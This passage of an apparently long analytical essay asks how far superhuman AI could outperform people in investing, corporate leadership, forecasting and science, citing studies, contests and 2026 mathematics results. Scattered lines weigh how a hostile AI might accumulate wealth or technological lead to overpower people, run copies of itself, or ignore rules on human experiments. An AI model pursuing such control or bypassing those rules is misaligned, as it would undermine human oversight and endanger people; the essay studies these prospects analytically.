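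Harvey also credits low trading costs and low staff turnover, since employees who leave take ideas with them. He expects rivals to work out the methods eventually.

The Medallion fund is the work of a large team and its computers, so its results are evidence of a lot of room above individual investors, but they don't show how much room there is above Medallion.

### What chief executives change

Trading is unusual in that its managers make millions of decisions, while researchers who study ordinary companies have only a few years of results for each chief executive. These researchers usually measure how much of the variation in return on assets, which is a year's profit as a percentage of what the company owns, goes with the calendar year, the industry and the company. They count any remaining difference between the periods when different people ran the company as the "CEO effect". Most estimates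 of this effect are near 15% of all the variation.

Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, used this method on real data and found a CEO effect of 17.7%. When he replaced every company's results with random numbers, the method still found an effect of 13.3%. He concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% could clearly be told apart from luck.

The method finds an effect in random numbers because luck doesn't average out over a few years, and what remains is attributed to the chief executive. The size of this error is predictable. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the test on 20,348 yearly results from 1,399 companies with 3,627 chief executives. The method adjusts one more number for each chief executive after a company's first, or 2,228 in all, and each explains about 1/20,348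 of purely random variation. Together they should explain 10.9%, and the random trials averaged 11.0%.

Quigley and Graffin argue that subtracting the full CEO effect found in random data from the real result overcorrects. In the real data, the year, industry and company already explain more than a third of the variation, so there is less luck to wrongly credit to CEOs than in random data, where all the variation is luck. A standard statistical correction gives a CEO effect of 13.0% in the real data and zero in the random data. A model designed for people grouped within companies gives 21.8% and 0.1%.

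Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect almost disappears whichever method is used. Luck that lasts for years would be especially hard to separate from leadership. For example, if a drug discovered by accident sells well for a decade, whoever runs the company during that time looks talented. The dispute is unsettled, and Quigley et al. (2021) still describe growing evidence that the effect is meaningfully large.

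In Quigley and Graffin's model, a chief executive one standard deviation better than average adds about 3.7 points to a return on assets that averages 4.6%. Under the low estimate, in which the CEO effect accounts for only 3.9% of the same variation, the gain would be about 1.6 points, still a third of the average company's profit. But these are associations, and better chief executives may also choose, or be hired by, companies that are about to do well.

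The same model gives some evidence on how long superior profits last. Lasting differences between companies in the same industry explained 21.1% of the variation from 1993 to 2012, a standard deviation of 3.6 points. These differences would be small if rivals quickly copied every advantage. Some of them may come from patents, brands or a lack of competitors, which a cleverer rival could not simply copy.

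### A tournament on 30 new ventures

Choosing which new product to back is more like an executive's work than trading shares is. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared people with large language models (LLMs) at this task, using projects whose results nobody yet knew.

Researchers took 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, all launched after the models' training data ended. A language model wrote a summary of about 500 words for each project, leaving out its name and how much it had raised so far. The forecasters made their predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, and the researchers archived them publicly before the results came in. The projects eventually raised between $10 and $481,926.

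Each of 19 models compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, 870 comparisons in all, and predicted which project would raise more. Each model's ranking was based on how many comparisons each project won. The researchers also recruited 346 managers online, had each judge three pairs, and pooled their answers into one ranking. Three current or recent business students with professional experience in fields such as venture capital or consulting ranked all 30 projects on camera, without AI or a search engine. Each received $400, and the best received another $400.

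The main measure was Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the gap between a project's predicted and actual rank, and n is the number of projects,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. The typical error in the table is the size of d that each score implies, measured in places out of 30. For a random ranking, it would be about 12 places. The last column is the money raised by a forecaster's top five picks divided by the money raised by the true top five.

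| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Typical error | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 6 places | 79% | over 83% |
| Best expert | 0.45 | 9 places | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, pooled | 0.19 | 11 places | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest expert | 0.04 | 12 places | 52% | under 50% |

The GPT-5 models mostly scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so the result does not depend on one lucky model. The lead over the best expert is less certain than it looks, however. With only 30 projects, the difference between 0.74 and 0.45 has a p-value of 0.063, which narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers were also comparing the best of 19 models with the best of three people, and the best of a larger group benefits more from luck. (The paper's introduction and discussion put the best expert at about 60% of pairs, but the results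 section gives 67%, which fits the correlation better.)

The last column depends mostly on whether forecasters put two projects in their top five, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, which together raised 78% of the top-five money. Anyone who picked both scored at least 78%, while anyone who missed one could score at most 66%. This is how the managers scored 85% despite their poor ranking.

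Combining forecasts hardly helped. Adding the best expert's ranking to Gemini's lowered the correlation to 0.67. Adding GPT-5 Mini's raised it to 0.77, a gain that could be due to chance. The researchers repeated the test on 26 later projects, with the models only. Scores were slightly lower, partly because many of those projects raised almost nothing and were hard to tell apart, but Gemini and the GPT-5 models were still among the best.

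Csaszar and colleagues do not claim that strategy has had its equivalent of Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov. They note that Kasparov was clearly the best human chess player, while nobody knows who the best judge of business strategy is. Forecasting Kickstarter projects also differs from managing a business. Results come quickly, competitors do not react to the forecasts, and the forecasters saw tidy summaries instead of the messy information managers usually have. They also did not have to make any project succeed. The researchers warn that people may do relatively better where a venture is more novel or its results take years to appear.

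The tournament barely tested the managers' collective judgment. They made roughly 1,000 judgments for 870 comparisons, so most comparisons depended on one person. The three experts were capable, but nothing suggests that they were among the world's best investors. The tournament is good evidence that AI beats experienced people at a quick screening task, but weaker evidence about how much room there is above the best investors.

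The test also did not include the price of a stake in each project. An investor profits by knowing something that the price does not already reflect. Most of the GPT-5 models ranked the projects very similarly, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97, so investors who relied on them would bid for the same ventures and drive up their prices. Csaszar and colleagues expect the advantage to shift to companies with private data, better questions and the ability to act quickly on a forecast.

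### AI agents with real money

In late 2025, the company Nof1 ran a contest in which six language models each got $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two and a half weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22%, another model made a small profit, and the other four lost roughly 30% to 60%.

This result can't be distinguished from luck. Suppose cryptocurrency prices typically move 50% in a year, and a trader with no skill takes positions worth five times its money. Over 17 days its results would have a standard deviation of about 54%, so it would gain 22% or more about a third of the time. If six such traders bet independently, at least one would do that well about nine times in ten. The profits that AI forecasting companies have made at Kalshi may also be luck.

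In the best-known test of an AI running a business, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude, Anthropic's language model, run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month in 2025. Claude lost money. It sold metal cubes below cost, let employees talk it into discounts and passed up an offer of $100 for drinks it could have bought for $15. The losses probably weren't due to bad luck, since any careful shopkeeper would have avoided these mistakes. But the test didn't include a human shopkeeper for comparison, and the model is now old.

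### Whether small edges compound

In the low-headroom world that Grace describes, much better commercial decisions add only some value, because most products, like the forks in her example, are already nearly good enough. Companies invent new strategies, rivals learn to counter them, and after a few rounds the market settles again. The slow progress of funds against their benchmarks is consistent with this.

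The opposing view is that the gains from a small edge compound if its owner keeps reinvesting them. If the market returns 7% a year, $10 billion invested in it grows to $38.7 billion in 20 years. A fund that beat the market by 5 points a year would turn the same $10 billion into $96.5 billion, about two and a half times as much. By Fama and French's estimate, an edge that large is four standard deviations above average, and about one fund in 32,000 would have it.

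Even so, investing this way is a slow route to control of an economy. If the fund began with 0.01% of the world's investments and everything else grew at 7% a year, it would need about 150 years to own 10%. At Medallion's 40% annual return, it would need only 26 years.

Limited capacity changes both calculations. If the extra 5 points are available only on the first $10 billion, and everything above that earns the market return, the fund gains an extra $500 million a year and ends up with $59.2 billion instead of $96.5 billion. By the last year, its return is less than 1 point above the market's. The effect on Medallion is far greater. If $10 billion grew at 40% a year for 20 years, it would become $8.4 trillion. If Medallion stayed at $10 billion and paid out its profits, it would produce $80 billion over the same period.

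An AI could try to avoid this limit by working in many markets at once. Ten unrelated strategies, each with room for $10 billion, would earn ten times as much as one. Renaissance has to find and keep rare people to develop a new strategy, while an AI could run more copies of itself. But its large trades would still move prices, and Renaissance's other funds suggest that even the people who built Medallion find it hard to build another fund like it.

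If every company can rent the same AI system, its gains mostly go to customers, as Grace expects. A company that kept a much better system to itself could stay ahead for a long time, as Renaissance has. Its trading profits would still come from other active investors, so it would have less to win if enough of them bought the whole market instead.

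## Science and technology

A cleverer scientist can leave everyone better off by inventing a cheaper battery or a better vaccine, whereas a cleverer trader profits at other traders' expense. But scientific gains are harder to keep to oneself, because once a discovery is public, rivals can use it, and so can the people a hostile AI would have to overpower. A lead in technology gives a military advantage only while its owner can keep others from catching up.

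How fast a superhuman mind could make discoveries depends on how much of the work is thinking and how much is waiting for cells to grow or factories to deliver.

### When thinking is only part of the work

Suppose thinking takes up a fraction p of the time in a project, and experiments, building and waiting take up the rest. If an AI does the thinking s times as fast, a project that used to take one unit of time now takes 1 − p for the unchanged part plus p/s for the thinking. So

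speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much a faster processor speeds up a program, also applies to research. If thinking takes half the time in a project, infinitely fast thinking would only double the pace.

| Share of the work that is thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
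| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Pure mathematics belongs near the bottom of the table and medicine near the top. If a new drug takes 12 years, with two spent thinking and ten spent testing in cells, animals and patients, instant thinking would still leave ten years of testing.

The formula describes a single project whose steps stay the same. A field can run many projects at once, so a million tireless researchers could deliver far more drugs a year if they had enough laboratories and patients, though each drug would still take ten years.

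Some scientific projects also need many workers. The Manhattan Project occupied about a hundred thousand people for several years, and Grace points out that it did not become drastically shorter when John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician, joined. A single AI somewhat cleverer than he was would probably not have built the bomb alone either. A developer could come closer to the project's scale by running many copies of one system.

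### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Borrowing from economics, he argues that a project may gain little from more intelligence if something else is holding it up, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. The possible limits he lists are the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

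He expects these limits to constrain intelligence at first, but thinks it will get around many of them later. He thinks more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as gene editing or a better microscope. He claims that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

His evidence is that the same few people often make several of them, that many projects began as cheap sidelines, and that some discoveries could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes in general.

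The CRISPR example suggests that thinking was the constraint, since the facts were already in the literature. But we can single out CRISPR only in hindsight. Thousands of other bacterial oddities never became useful, and researchers would have had to test those too. Successful scientists also attract money and good students, so repeated success is partly a result of earlier success. Amodei's tenfold figure is an informed guess by a former biologist whose company now sells AI. It also concerns the discovery of tools, and a treatment built with a new tool still has to go through trials.

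### Why new ideas cost more

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much progress each researcher brings. They start from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year for decades, doubling every two years. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, so each researcher's productivity fell by nearly 7% a year. In the American economy as a whole, research productivity has fallen about 41-fold since the 1930s.

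These figures allow a rough estimate of the gains behind Grace's guess that AI would bring a brief golden age of science. On the chip figures, each doubling cut research productivity by about 13%. If research effort jumped tenfold and then stayed level, progress would start ten times as fast and slow down as ideas became harder to find. It would return to its old pace after about 13 years and 17 doublings, compared with about seven doublings in that time at the old pace. Transistors can't shrink that far, so the golden age in chips would end sooner. The gain would be smaller across the whole economy, where research productivity fell by about 5% a year while efficiency grew by less than 2%. At those rates, a tenfold jump in effort would be offset after little more than one doubling of efficiency.

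Chips kept improving on schedule while the cost of improving them rose, so the rising cost does not show that a ceiling is near. Bloom and colleagues' figures also do not show why the cost rose. Good ideas may be running out for any mind, or people may need ever longer training to reach the frontier of a field. An AI that has already read the literature would not need that training, but a shortage of ideas would still slow it down.

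### Mathematics

Mathematics needs no laboratory and gives AI developers an advantage that most sciences lack. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* explains that answers are right or wrong, so models can learn from their mistakes. Five years ago an OpenAI model scored 55% on a test of school maths, slightly below a group of children aged nine to 12.

FrontierMath is a set of research-level problems from the research institute Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model solved about 5% of FrontierMath's hardest tier in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026. Hardly any mathematician could match that across so many fields. But the people who set the problems knew the answers, so the test gives little evidence about whether AI can find new mathematics.

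Open problems are a better test. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of unsolved problems, that among n points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows hardly faster than n. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* then announced results by an early version of Astra, including work on three more problems from Erdős's list (numbers 146, 180 and 183). The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the computing needed to find all ten would have cost roughly $2,000.

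On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, on 372 groups of problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were claimed as solved in full and another 27% in special cases. That is about 230 claimed full solutions, or 6% of the problems the model tried. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, and has not published the list of failures.

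### The state of the checking

About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The others depend on human readers, who soon found mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised another 14. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable, with some possibly serious errors among the proofs that lack a Lean version. He also advises treating the claim about single prompts as unverified until other people can run the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI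 just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

Lean checks the logic of a proof but doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the question mathematicians were asking. Leech and colleagues noted four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed this match. An earlier case did involve a mismatch. In September OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof attached. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code and the written paper contain different arguments, though Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem (described in the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*).

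Even correct proofs can be hard to use. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not follow the paper that solved one of his favourite problems. If a specialist needed two weeks for each manuscript, reading all 722 would take about 28 years. Understanding proofs may now be the slow step, as finding them used to be. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute cites a study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. However, an AI that built directly on its own checked proofs would not have to wait for human readers.

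### How far ahead of mathematicians

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with Claude. The hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and a day later the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library certified both the statement and the proof (Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)).

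A correct proof does not settle whether the work required more than a human could manage. By Alpöge's account, he chose the general approach of combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and found the right situation to apply them to. Claude then supplied dozens of steps that astonished him, according to the letter that thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Lean can check the proof but not who had which idea, and Alpöge is an Anthropic employee who made the announcement around the time of the company's stock market debut.

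People were close behind on several of these problems. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis of more than 900 pages without AI, though he says it still has many problems. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster were working on Navier–Stokes when OpenAI published, and they accused the company of using their ideas, which it denies. Three computer scientists hurried out a milestone on the Unique Games conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, because they had heard rumours of an AI proof (Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026)).

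Some of AI's lead over human experts seems to come from the amount of work it can do. OpenAI's model proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles, is mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists accepted the result in November but said they did not fully understand the written proof. The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped formulate the problem, says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s.

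These results show a great deal of room above the best individual mathematicians, at least in speed and breadth. The Riemann proof is the best evidence so far that this is also true of new ideas. Nobody knows how much further machines can improve, but the model failed on roughly nine in ten of the 4,000 problems, so it has not reached the limit.

Much less has changed outside mathematics. Witten calls the Yang–Mills proof a very important milestone but doubts it will change how physicists work, because they already trusted the theory. Most mathematicians also already believed the Riemann hypothesis. Results that overturn a belief could matter more. In October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely assumed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. If the disproof holds, faster algorithms are possible for those problems than was assumed, but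 nobody yet knows how much faster practical programs could become.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggests that such ability may not extend far beyond abstract areas like mathematics and coding. Yudkowsky expects the methods to work for anything with a definite test, including improving AI itself. Both could be right, because much of science has no quick, definite test.

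### Research without an answer key

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on this kind of work in July. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering on their own, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same result.

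There are only two cases, the judges had already answered the questions in their own way, and newer models have appeared since. But sound engineering and unconvincing research are what one would expect if the agents learned most from tasks that a computer can mark. A computer can check whether a program runs, but only an experienced reader can judge whether an experiment answers the question. OpenAI's release offers a hint of evidence the other way. According to Infobae, several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the problems itself, because they were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer the question of whether it had.

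Laboratory science is harder still to assess, because people usually do part of the work. In September 2026 Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude's contribution was at most the time it saved on the steps that remained after that work. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same unpublished data to another strong team without the AI and see how long the team took.

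### Working around the experiments

The speed-up formula treats the experiments as fixed, and Amodei's main reply to pessimists is that they are not. A virtual biologist could invent a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. If better methods cut the time for experiments by a factor e, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p)/e + p/s)

If a project is half thought and half experiment, and thinking becomes instant, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 2e, where e is how many times faster the experiments run. Experiments that take a fifth of the time would therefore make the project ten times as fast. People who disagree about how long a golden age would last largely disagree about how much faster experiments would become.

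Choosing experiments well can greatly shorten a search. Suppose one of 1,000 genes causes a disease, and a week-long test can show whether that gene is in any chosen batch. Testing genes one at a time takes about 500 weeks on average. Testing half of the remaining genes each week takes ten weeks. A researcher who numbers the genes in binary can finish in one week by testing ten batches at once, one for each digit. Each batch contains the genes that have a 1 in that place, so a positive result means that digit of the gene's number is 1, and a negative result means it is 0.

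Even the most capable mind would need at least ten yes-or-no tests to be sure of finding the gene in this example, because nine tests can distinguish only 512 cases. Biologists already pool samples in this way, and real diseases often involve many genes and unreliable tests. The room for improvement is in the experiments that scientists still choose badly, and nobody knows what share of all experiments those are.

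Simulation can replace some experiments. The program AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape in minutes, while a laboratory might need months to work it out. It can do this because it learned from more than 100,000 shapes that laboratories had worked out over several decades. Where such data are missing, a simulator can mislead a chemist, much as the Stratego program Ataraxos went wrong when its search relied too heavily on its own model.

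In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were a known sign of danger. A trial that counted deaths later found that patients given the drugs were more likely to die. A more capable researcher might have doubted sooner that suppressing the heartbeats saved lives, but would have needed the trial, or something like it, to be sure. Better judgment would help more by raising the share of trials that succeed. If one drug in three passed instead of one in ten, the same hospitals and volunteers would yield more than three times as many drugs, although each would take as long as before.

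Some delays come from rules rather than nature. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, which learned chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took over two decades because each round of testing on public roads had to be safe. They expect societies to refuse a rapid expansion of experiments on people, and think societies should refuse. An AI that ignored such rules could learn faster than one that followed them, so the rules would least constrain the kind of system that worries people most, although that system would still need laboratories and test subjects that nobody was monitoring.
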